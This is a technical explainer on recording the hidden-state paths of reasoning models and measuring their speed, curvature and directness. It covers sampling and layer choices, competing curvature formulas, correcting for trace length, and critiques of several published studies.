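# Measuring the hidden-state paths of reasoning models: speed, curvature, phases and success

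## What a hidden-state path is and what researchers hope to read from it

A language model computes a long list of numbers for every piece of text it reads or writes. This list is the model's hidden state at that place in the text, and it marks a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. The hidden states of a whole text, taken in order, form a path through that space. Researchers have measured how long, how bent and how clustered such paths are, first for ordinary sentences and more recently for the pages of working that reasoning models write before they answer. They hope the shape of the path carries information about the reasoning that is hard to get from the text alone.

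### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To extend a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains around 100,000 tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes this loop for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

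Each run passes through a stack of layers. An embedding step first turns every token into a vector of fixed length, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

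The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term works on each token's vector separately. The result, $h_\ell$, is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into the probabilities for the next token. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares the two processes to a token clock and a layer clock, where the layer clock completes a full run within each tick of the token clock. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout.

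GPT-2 Small (2019) has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The states of a text form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) uses $h_{t,l}$ for the vector at token position $t$ and layer $l$.

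### Reasoning models and an example trace

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering it. Users first got models to write this text with prompts like "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model has had further training to write long chains of thought unprompted.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to train a reasoning model. The company started with a model trained only to predict text and sampled 16 responses to each of many questions with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning then raised the probability of the better-scoring responses. The score depended on the final answer and the format, not on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly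 became more frequent. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that these models often begin a reconsideration with words like "wait" or "alternatively", which are called reflection markers.

The format part of the score required the model to put its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. These thinking delimiters help researchers measure a path because they mark where the trace, the text written before the final answer, starts and stops. Ordinary chat models have no such tags, so when Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) compared them with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, they had to infer where a chat model's trace ended from signs such as the first block of code or the first boxed answer.

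In this invented example, which is far shorter than a real one, the question is how many posts a straight 60-metre fence needs, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Set-up | The fence is 60 metres long, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end. |
| Attempt | 60 / 5 = 12, so it needs 12 posts. |
| "Wait" | Wait, 12 is the number of gaps, not the number of posts. |
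| Correction | There is one more post than there are gaps, so it needs 13. |
| Check | A 10-metre fence has 2 gaps and posts at 0, 5 and 10, which makes 3. That fits. |
| Answer | The fence needs 13 posts. |

The first five rows are the trace. The closing delimiter follows the check, and the answer comes after it.

### From the trace to a path

The fence-post trace has about 90 tokens. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, its grid holds 2,880 vectors, or about 12 million numbers. A path is the sequence of states at a single layer, say the sixteenth, from the first token to the last, so this trace gives a path of about 90 points. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) defines the path as the sequence $(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T)$ and takes the points from the final layer. Gjølbye and colleagues used five evenly spaced layers and kept every tenth token. The difference between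 two successive points is the step vector, and its length is the speed.

The state at each token produces the probabilities for the next token. In the example, the model therefore samples "Wait" using the state at the full stop that ends the attempt. The state at "Wait" comes one position later, after the model has taken in the word as input. Researchers therefore need different points on the path to study what leads up to a reflection marker and what follows it.

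The word "path" also suggests more continuity than the computation has. The path is a real record of successive states, but the model does not compute each state directly from the last. Attention at layer 16 reads the earlier tokens' states as they left layer 15, so a point on the layer-16 path can influence the next point only through the token the model draws next. Neighbouring points are linked mostly because they share text. For example, the states at tokens 50 and 51 both depend on the question and the first 50 tokens of the trace.

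A path across layers at one token runs along a row of the grid instead of down a column. It has the same number of points for every text and describes how the model arrives at a single prediction. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) studied a version of this path by averaging the states over all tokens of a prompt at each layer and following the average through the layers. Paths bent more sharply for multi-step reasoning and analogy prompts than for small variations in wording, with mean turns of 0.71–0.83 radians against 0.27–0.31. But the prompts were 5 to 15 tokens long, and the measurement covered only the reading of the prompt, so the result doesn't show how a path bends while a model writes a trace. The three "phases" that Lombardo and colleagues describe are also stretches of layers, not stages of reasoning such as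 exploring or verifying.

Papers use "trajectory" for both objects and for others. In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026), it means the sequence of input embeddings, which depends only on the wording. Specialists also mix up the two axes. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues list a well-known 2023 study by Hosseini and Fedorenko among those that follow one token across layers, but that study followed words within each layer and then compared the layers.

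Researchers must run a model from its weights to read its hidden states, because chat windows and ordinary paid interfaces return text. Pandey and colleagues therefore left out models available only through an interface. DeepSeek-AI released the R1 weights along with several smaller models trained on R1's traces, and four of the six reasoning models in the comparison by Gjølbye and colleagues come from that release. Those six range from roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. Only the companies that run closed models can check whether the same patterns hold in them.

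### Probes, steering and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts some property, such as whether the current sentence is a check. The usual linear probe multiplies each of the state's 4,096 numbers by a learned weight and adds the results. If a probe predicts well on traces it did not see in training, the property is present in the state in an easily readable form. Pandey and colleagues note that probes are limited because the analyst must specify in advance what to look for. A more serious limit is that a probe may detect information that doesn't affect what the model writes next.

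Steering addresses that second limit. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model is generating, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and observes how the text changes as the strength $\alpha$ varies. If adding a "backtracking" vector produces more backtracking, the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour. The control is a random vector of the same length, since any large enough change to the hidden states disturbs the text. An early study that both read and edited hidden states was *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). A linear readout recovered the properties and relations of things in a story from the states of two older models, BART and T5, and edits to those states altered the generated text in predictable ways.

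AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, such as correct and incorrect traces. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. For example, if three correct traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not rise just because one group is much larger than the other.

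### Where the idea came from

Measuring paths in language models goes back to work on vision. Olivier Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the visual system transforms a changing scene so that its internal path becomes straighter, because a straight path is easy to extend into the future. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested the same idea on GPT-2 models with 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words. At each layer they computed the average angle between successive step vectors. In the trained models this angle fell from the first layers to the middle ones, then tended to rise again towards the output. In an untrained copy of the largest model, the angle did not fall between the first and middle layers.

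Larger models straightened sentence paths more, as did models trained on more text, up to 100 million words, after which the effect levelled off. Sentences that the model continued had straighter paths than the human originals. These results fit the view that straightening helps prediction, but Hosseini and Fedorenko did not test it causally. They also name a rival explanation, which is that context changes slowly in ordinary text and this alone could make a path straighter.

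The basic observation has held up. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports it in the much larger Gemma-2-27B, where the effect is strongest in layers 15 to 25 and weaker for random text. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, found a counterpart in brain scans of people listening to speech. The paths are only relatively straight, though. Anderson measured an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in chains of thought, a turn of roughly 114 degrees, so the path zigzags. That figure comes from the final layer, where some straightening has already been undone. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also found that direction almost never persists from one word to the next at the layer used for prediction. Hosseini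 and Fedorenko's study is part of the subject's history because it supplied a method and a reason to care about shape, but it did not involve reasoning.

A second earlier study related shape to the validity of reasoning. In *Geometric Analysis of Reasoning Trajectories*, Marín (2024) used phase space, which in physics describes a system's state by its position and momentum. The study used chains of facts that answered school science questions. Marín treated each statement in a chain as a position and the difference between successive statements as the momentum. Each chain's "energy" combined a kinetic term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p\rVert^2$ for momentum $p$, with a term for relevance to the question.

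The points in this study were embeddings of finished statements, made by BERT, a separate model that encodes text but does not generate it. They therefore represent what the statements say, not the computation that produced them. The results were also weak. Energies of valid and invalid chains overlapped heavily, and the paper describes valid chains as higher in energy in one analysis and lower in another. One classifier reached 90% accuracy, but judging by the error rates Marín gives elsewhere, only about one chain in ten was valid, so labelling every chain invalid would have done about as well. Marín concedes that the link to physics is "largely metaphorical". Later work has applied the same terms (position, speed and curvature) to models' own hidden states.

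### What the measurements are meant to find out

Reasoning models write more on harder problems. Gjølbye and colleagues ask whether a model that does so is working differently or only for longer. If it is only working for longer, recent gains from reasoning training may come largely from better control over how much computation to use, whereas a different process would mean that training has changed how the computation unfolds. Token counts cannot settle the question. Farid ran a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 18 school mathematics problems at a low sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random. In 13 of the 18 traces, the model kept returning to the same step with small rephrasings until it ran out of its 1,024 tokens, so the length of those traces came from repetition. Analysts could in principle use the hidden-state path to distinguish this repetition from steady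 progress, once they have allowed for the mechanical effect of length on the path's shape.

Researchers also want to know what kind of work a model is doing at each moment. In the fence-post trace, the attempt and the check are both small sums, but they serve different purposes, so their hidden states might differ. A reader can label the parts of a trace this tidy by eye, but real traces are messier, and a "Wait" may begin a true correction or return to the same line of work. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) presents the geometry of the states as a complement to reading the text that would still be available if the text became illegible.

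Researchers hope to use the path to detect when reasoning is going wrong. For example, the path might have shown a problem if the fence-post trace had stopped at 12 posts. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that speed and curvature carry information about success that the final state lacks. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses curvature and a measure of spread to trigger extra reasoning at critical turns in a conversation. Success on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, while token cost fell by 11.2%. The gain could come from the extra reasoning, its timing, or both, and a comparison with randomly timed triggers is needed to tell how much the geometry contributed.

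## Recording a path and computing its speed and curvature

Before computing speed or curvature, a researcher has to decide which tokens to keep, which layer to read, and where the reasoning starts and stops. Published studies differ on all three, and these choices change the measured speed and curvature.

### Which tokens to keep

The fullest record keeps the state at every token, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Scalars* for TRACED, a method for judging reasoning by the shape of its path. This takes a lot of storage. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, a 10,000-token trace fills about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping every tenth token at five layers, as Gjølbye and colleagues did, cuts this to about 41 megabytes. Saving states still slowed their models down a great deal, and their local runs took weeks to months and produced a public archive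 of about 3 terabytes. They also concede that a fixed interval may miss finer structure. For example, a particular "Wait" has a one-in-ten chance of being recorded.

A researcher can record the states without slowing generation by letting the model finish and then feeding the whole trace back in. This gives the same states, apart from small rounding differences, because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point.

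In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) cut each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the states within each block. This smooths out the jitter between tokens and leaves the slower movement. They chose 500 because even the dataset with the shortest responses averaged 5,000 tokens per response, which gives about ten points per path. Blocks of 300 tokens separated correct from incorrect traces equally well. Blocks that ended at line breaks worked less well for comparing models because their sizes varied too much between models. One drawback of averaging is that it can merge an attempt, a "Wait" and a correction into a single point.

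A middle option is to record the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) did this in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collecting about 40,000 moves between sentences from eight models. Moves between tokens were noisy and mostly small, which they attributed to syntax. Moves between sentences were orders of magnitude larger, which they interpreted as shifts in meaning. Size alone can't establish that, because a sentence spans many tokens and the state has more text over which to drift. They also discarded moves below a minimum size, which gives a cleaner path but could remove the very stretches where a model is making no progress.

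In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) told their models to start each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and recorded the hidden state at the token just before each marker. At that point the model has finished one step and not yet begun the next, so the third point on one path corresponds to the third point on another. Without the instruction, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B still wrote such markers in 64.5% of its answers to school mathematics problems. For the remaining answers, Sun and colleagues used natural boundaries such as paragraph breaks, numbered items and the ends of sentences. Numbered steps suit tidy solutions better than long traces with many restarts, where a correction to step 2 may come after step 4.

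The number of points in a path depends on how the researcher samples the tokens. The 90-token fence-post trace gives 90 points if the researcher keeps every token, 9 if they keep every tenth token, and 6 if they keep only sentence ends. Averaging over every 500 tokens gives a single point, which is too few to form a path.

### Which layer to read

Jiang and colleagues, Carson and Reisizadeh, and Sun and colleagues all measured distances at the final layer. Sun and colleagues chose it because it reflects the outcome of all the earlier processing and because the states of different steps were generally easiest to tell apart there. But the final layer is also the most closely tied to the choice of the next token, and Hosseini and Fedorenko found that paths tended to become less straight again towards the output. *Geometry of Divergence* instead uses a fixed intermediate layer, such as layer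 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gjølbye and colleagues reported the median result across five layers, from the first to the last, which guards against a finding that holds at only one depth. In their reasoning models, the correlation between a logic puzzle's difficulty and the directness of the path, adjusted for trace length, ranged from −0.30 to +0.49 across layers. On programming problems, it was positive at all five. Speed may be less sensitive to the choice of layer. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), the amount of change from token to token separated correct from incorrect traces across a broad range of layers, while the amount of change from layer to layer did so only at a few depths.

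Vilas and colleagues computed their measures at every layer and averaged the results. For raw distances, layers with longer vectors contribute more to this average.

Some common software returns the last layer's states after a final rescaling step that it does not apply to the states of earlier layers. Anyone comparing the last layer with earlier ones should check whether its states have been rescaled.

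### Where the reasoning begins and ends

In reasoning models, thinking delimiters separate the reasoning from the answer, and Gjølbye and colleagues found no empty tagged blocks. For chat models, they used the first code block or boxed answer as the marker, or the first "SATISFIABLE" or "UNSATISFIABLE" in puzzles about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. They used answer tags as a fallback. If the software found no marker, it counted the chat model's entire output as reasoning, which happened in 2.6% to 10.1% of traces, depending on the group of models.

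Such rules can cut off a trace too early. On programming problems, the boundary typically fell more than nine-tenths of the way through the output of the listed reasoning models, but only 38% of the way through the output of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model. The chat model's path therefore omits any reasoning it did while writing or explaining its code.

Gjølbye and colleagues checked how much this mattered by repeating the analysis on the full outputs. The correlation between difficulty and directness changed by 0.009 on average for reasoning models and by 0.090 for chat models, with a maximum of 0.221. These changes were too small to overturn their main result on programming, but they might be large enough to overturn a smaller difference between the two kinds of model.

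A study should also specify whether the path includes the delimiters themselves, because net displacement and directness depend heavily on the first and last states. A delimiter is an unusual token, and its state may lie far from those of ordinary words.

### The formulas

The recorded states are $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T$. If the researcher kept the state at every tenth token, each step covers ten tokens, so the speed is a distance per ten tokens.

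| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Step vector | $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ |
| Speed | $\lVert v_t \rVert$ |
| Path length | $L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert v_t \rVert$ |
| Net displacement | $\Delta = \lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert$ |
| Directness | $D = \Delta / L$ |
| Cosine between successive steps | $\cos\theta_t = \dfrac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$ |

The angle $\theta_t$ is the turn the path makes at $h_t$. Its cosine is 1 if the path continues straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and −1 if it reverses direction. *Geometry of Divergence* calls this cosine "temporal curvature", which is confusing because it is highest where the path is straightest. Hosseini and Fedorenko used the angle itself, and so did Pandey and colleagues for paths across layers. Vilas and colleagues took the cosine between each step and the overall displacement, which measures whether a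 step heads towards the path's endpoint.

If a path had no order, with every state an independent random draw around a fixed centre, the cosine between successive steps would average about −0.5, because each state ends one step and starts the next. Anderson's figure of −0.4 for chains of thought is close to that, so a strong zigzag is not by itself a sign of hesitation.

Menger curvature takes three successive points, draws the circle that passes through them, and divides 1 by its radius. A tight bend has a small circle and so a high curvature. In terms of the triangle that the points form,

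$$\kappa_t^{\text{Menger}} = \frac{4 \times \text{area}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert \, \lVert h_{t+1} - h_{t-1} \rVert} = \frac{2 \sin\theta_t}{\lVert h_{t+1} - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, prefer Menger curvature to the cosine because it reflects distance as well as angle, so the same turn gives a higher curvature when the steps are shorter. An error in their appendix could carry over into code for the formula. The proof gives the third side of the triangle as the difference of the two steps, but it is their sum. Gjølbye and colleagues also used Menger curvature, but studied how much it varies along a path instead of its average.

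TRACED uses a formula from the geometry of smooth curves. It treats the step vector as a velocity and the change between successive steps, $a_t = v_{t+1} - v_t$, as an acceleration:

$$\kappa_t^{\text{TRACED}} = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v_t \rVert^2 \lVert a_t \rVert^2 - (v_t \cdot a_t)^2}}{\lVert v_t \rVert^3} = \frac{\lVert v_{t+1} \rVert \sin\theta_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert^2}$$

Jiang and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Substituting $v_{t+1} - v_t$ for $a_t$ gives the simpler form on the right. The length of the earlier step is squared in the denominator, so one very short step can produce a very large curvature. For example, a right-angled turn from a step of length 0.1 into a step of length 3 has a curvature of 300. This is a weakness because TRACED averages curvature over the whole path, and a few very short steps could dominate that average.

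### A worked example

For example, suppose a two-dimensional path passes through (0,0), (3,0), (3,4) and (6,4). Its steps are (3,0), (0,4) and (3,0), with speeds of 3, 4 and 3, so its length is 10. The displacement from start to finish is (6,4), which has length $\sqrt{36 + 16} = 7.21$, so the directness is 7.21/10, or 0.72. Both turns are right angles, so both cosines are 0.

At the first bend, the three points form a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and an area of 6, so the Menger curvature is (4 × 6)/(3 × 4 × 5) = 0.4. The triangle at the second bend has the same sides, so its curvature is also 0.4. The TRACED formula gives 4/9 ≈ 0.44 at the first bend and 3/16 ≈ 0.19 at the second. These values differ only because the path enters one bend on its short side and the other on its long side.

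*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) also combines velocity and acceleration, but estimates the velocity from the points on both sides of the bend. With evenly numbered points, this gives yet another value, 0.77 at both corners. Because the result depends on the formula, a published curvature value means little without it.

Keeping fewer points can change a path's measured length and directness even when the underlying movement is the same. In the example, without the point (3,0), the path runs straight from (0,0) to (3,4), so its length falls from 10 to 8 and its directness rises from 0.72 to 0.90.

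The table compares this path with a copy that has all coordinates doubled, and with a path that goes from (0,0) to (4,0) and then back to (1,0).

| Measure | Example path | Coordinates doubled | Path that turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds | 3, 4, 3 | 6, 8, 6 | 4, 3 |
| Path length | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Net displacement | 7.21 | 14.42 | 1 |
| Directness | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Cosines | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1 |
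| Menger curvature | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 |
| TRACED curvature | 0.44, 0.19 | 0.22, 0.09 | 0 |

In the last column, the path makes the sharpest turn possible, yet both curvatures are zero, as they would be if it had continued straight. This is because the three points lie on one line, so the triangle they form has no area. Only the cosine and the low directness show the reversal. Using curvature to detect backtracking can therefore miss a path that literally turns back.

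Exact reversals hardly ever occur in thousands of dimensions, but near-reversals are also a problem. If a step of length 4 is followed by a step of length 3, the Menger curvature is 0.30 for a turn of 170 degrees and 0.05 for a turn of 10 degrees. The TRACED formula gives 0.03 for both because the two angles have the same sine. With fixed step lengths, its value rises until the turn reaches 90 degrees and then falls. Anderson's average turn was about 114 degrees, so a sharper zigzag on such a path could register as a lower curvature. The simplest safeguard is to report the cosine of the turning angle alongside any curvature.

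In the doubled path, speed, length and displacement double, both curvatures halve, and directness and cosine stay the same. Curvature therefore depends on scale, although Jiang and colleagues write that dividing by the cube of the speed ensures "scale-invariance". Hidden states usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them, and their scale also differs between models. So a curvature of 0.4 at layer 10 of one model and 0.2 at layer 20 of another may describe paths of the same shape.

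One way to avoid this problem is to compare paths only within a single model and layer, as Gjølbye and colleagues did when they correlated difficulty with path shape separately for each combination. Another is to multiply a path's curvature by its average speed, which cancels the units. With Menger curvature, the product is 1.33 for both the original path and the doubled one.

### Measuring distance through the unembedding matrix

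Raw distance is also sensitive to outliers. In many language models, a few of the numbers in a hidden state are far larger than the rest, and they dominate any distance. Suppose that 4,095 of the 4,096 numbers change by 0.1 each and the remaining one changes by 50. The step's length is then 50.4, and that single number accounts for 98% of the squared length. If that number swings back and forth, the whole path appears to zigzag, whatever the others do. Jiang and colleagues warn that measurements on raw states would probably pick up numerical noise instead of progress in the reasoning.

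Their remedy, which they take from Manson, weights each change by its effect on the model's predictions. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, the model's final matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and gives every token a score, which the model then turns into a probability. The length of a step becomes the size of the change in these scores:

$$\lVert v \rVert_G = \sqrt{v^\top G v} = \lVert W_U v \rVert, \qquad G = W_U^\top W_U$$

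A researcher computes $G$ only once. It has only as many rows and columns as the hidden state has numbers, so the researcher doesn't need to store 100,000 scores for each token.

This can change the measured directness substantially. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, the path from the worked example becomes (0,0), (6,0), (6,0.4), (12,0.4). Its directness rises from 0.72 to 0.97 because the sideways step, which hardly affects the predictions, shrinks from length 4 to 0.4.

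This measure can register a change even when the probabilities stay the same, contrary to what Jiang and colleagues say. For example, adding 1 to each of 100,000 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged but counts as a distance of 316. Subtracting the average score first would fix this. More seriously, the measure covers only the next token. A hidden state may also contain information that the model will use much later, such as which case to try after the current one, and a change in that information could have almost no effect on the scores. The measure matches the probabilities even less closely at earlier layers, because the remaining layers transform the state before the model applies the matrix.

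Manson developed the measure for a different kind of path, which follows each token of a short prompt through the layers of two small models. Replacing a neutral word with an emotionally charged one, such as "repeatedly" with "desperately", changed how the path bent, and in the larger model stronger words had a larger effect. Manson acknowledges that the study did not compare these results with scrambled prompts or random weights. Pandey and colleagues ran a similar control on their paths across layers and found that with random embeddings, the differences between kinds of prompt shrank to less than 0.05 radians. Manson also warns that curvature estimated from three points may become unstable on long sequences, and a reasoning trace is far longer than any path in Manson's study.

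TRACED uses traces already labelled correct or incorrect to find eight directions in which the two groups move most differently, and it keeps only the part of the path along those directions. It then computes curvature and displacement divided by the number of steps. Both measures therefore describe a small, deliberately selected part of the movement and are not comparable with values from full hidden states.

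### The same deduction in different topics and languages

Zhou and colleagues used these quantities to test whether a path reflects the logic of a text or only its subject matter. They propose that the subject determines where the path lies, while the logic determines how it moves. To separate the two, they had GPT-5 write 30 abstract deductions of 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. This gave 2,430 texts, presumably including the 30 symbolic originals.

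One deduction begins with the premises "A implies B" and "B implies C". In the weather version, moist air over a city brings thunderclouds, and thunderclouds bring heavy rain. In the finance version, a firm that earns enough to cover its interest counts as able to pay, and a firm that is able to pay gets a new loan. The later steps in both versions draw the same logical conclusions in the same order.

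Zhou and colleagues ran these texts through six models and averaged the final-layer states over the tokens of each step, so each path has 8 to 16 points. They compared pairs of paths by the cosine between their states (position), the cosine between their step vectors (velocity), and the correlation between their Menger curvatures. The correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a path's coordinates doesn't change it.

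The table gives the average similarity of texts that share the same logic, the same topic or the same language. The last column gives the results for Qwen3 0.6B on texts with their steps in random order.

| Similarity | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Qwen2 0.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | LLaMA3 8B | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, same logic | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
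| Position, same topic | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Position, same language | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, same logic | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Velocity, same topic | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Velocity, same language | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, same logic | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
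| Curvature, same topic | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Curvature, same language | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Position depends mostly on language, but velocity and curvature are most similar between texts with the same logic. The curvature result is substantial, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.58 for shared logic and 0.17 or less for a shared topic or language. The velocity result is much weaker than the paper's use of "dominant" suggests, since a cosine of 0.17 is an angle of about 80 degrees. The pattern is very stable across the six models, though five come from one family and the largest has only 8 billion parameters.

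When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps of each text, the similarities in velocity and curvature almost disappeared, while the similarities in position hardly changed. They conclude that models learn logical structure by learning to predict text, and that this counts against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only imitate surface patterns.

The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, because texts with the same logic also have the same layout. In the published example, the "if … then" sentences and the plain statements of fact are in the same places in every version. The conclusions all carry references such as "from [1] and [5]", and the numbers at each step are the same whether the text is in English or German, about weather or finance. A model that responded only to the type of each sentence and the numbers in brackets could produce similar bends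 at similar places. Shuffling can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it disrupts both the layout and the logic. A better control would change only one of them, either by making the deductions invalid or by varying the layout.

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) criticizes Zhou and colleagues' analysis as largely theoretical and centred on idealized logic instead of the noisy text that models usually handle. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) applied the same curvature similarity to chains of 6 to 11 reasoning steps. The similarity stayed stable in BERT, which reads a whole text at once, but drifted markedly in a Qwen model that, like all six models in the table, reads from left to right. This difference is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' suggestion of a possibly universal law.

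The results also concern text that the models were given, and Zhou and colleagues limit their claims to understanding, not generation. The same computation works on generated text, because a model forms the same hidden states for the same tokens whether it reads or writes them. But a model's own trace has no numbered premises, its steps vary widely in length, and it may abandon a line of argument and return to it later. All of the deductions in the dataset were also meant to be valid, so the experiment cannot show whether a path bends differently when the reasoning goes wrong. Testing that on real traces would require passages in which a model makes the same inference in different words and passages in which it attempts the inference and fails.

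## Removing the effects of trace length

The traces that models write themselves vary in length far more than the 8- to 16-step deductions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and length alone changes the shape of a path. It affects directness most. Each new step adds its full length to the path, but it increases the distance between the first and last points only to the extent that it leads away from the start. So unless a path keeps a constant direction, its directness falls as it gets longer, whatever the model is doing.

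This matters because trace length varies with what researchers want to study. Reasoning models write more on harder problems, and Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that they also use more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right. A raw comparison of hard with easy problems, or of incorrect with correct traces, is therefore partly a comparison of long paths with short ones.

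### Baselines from random paths

In a random walk, each step goes in a fresh random direction. If all $T$ steps have length $s$, the path length is $Ts$. The squared distance from start to finish is the sum of the squared steps plus the products of different steps, and those products average out to zero. The distance is therefore about $s\sqrt{T}$, and

$$D \approx \frac{s\sqrt{T}}{Ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

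A path can also stay around a fixed centre, with each state an independent random draw. In thousands of dimensions, any two such states are about the same distance $s$ apart, including the first and last. The path's displacement is therefore about $s$ however many steps it has, while its total length over $T$ steps is about $Ts$, so directness is about $1/T$.

The two processes also differ in the angle between successive steps. In a random walk the steps are independent, so the expected cosine is 0. For scattered points it is −1/2, as noted earlier, because successive steps share a state with opposite signs. Their dot product therefore averages minus the variance of the points, while each step's squared length averages twice that variance.

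| Random process | Directness at T = 100 | Directness at T = 400 | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Random walk that tends to turn back | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
| Independent points around a centre | 0.01 | 0.0025 | −0.5 |
| Points that keep a fifth of the previous deviation | 0.011 | 0.0028 | −0.4 |

Biologists encountered this problem earlier because they use the same ratio for the tracks of animals and cells. In *Random walk models in biology*, Codling et al. (2008) warn that paths are very hard to compare this way unless they have similar numbers of steps. In *Dynamics of single human embryonic stem cells and their pairs* (2016), the straightness of the cells' tracks fell over about seven hours at close to the rate for a random walk. The effect remains even when a path tends to keep going in the same direction. For steps of equal length, where the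 cosine of the angle between successive steps averages $c$, the displacement formula in Codling et al. implies a directness of about $\sqrt{(1+c)/(1-c)}\,/\sqrt{T}$ for long walks. With $c = 0.5$, this is 0.17 at 100 steps and half that at 400.

The last row of the table describes points that are only partly independent. If each state keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous state's deviation from the centre and adds fresh noise, the expected cosine is $-(1-\varphi)/2$. The turning angle therefore falls from 120 degrees when $\varphi$ is 0 towards 90 degrees as $\varphi$ approaches 1. Xu (2025) simulated this relationship for work on brain responses to speech.

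These baselines show that a zigzag like the one in chains of thought can arise without reasoning. Anderson found an average cosine of about −0.4 in law, science, programming and mathematics, and in models of both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The paper treats this as a universal signature of transformer reasoning and suggests that attention and feed-forward layers pull in opposite directions. But points that keep a fifth of their previous deviation give exactly −0.4 without reasoning or opposing layers, and would do so in any subject and at any scale. A random walk that tends to turn back can also have the same cosine. The two processes differ about sixfold in directness at 100 steps, so a researcher needs to measure both cosine and directness.

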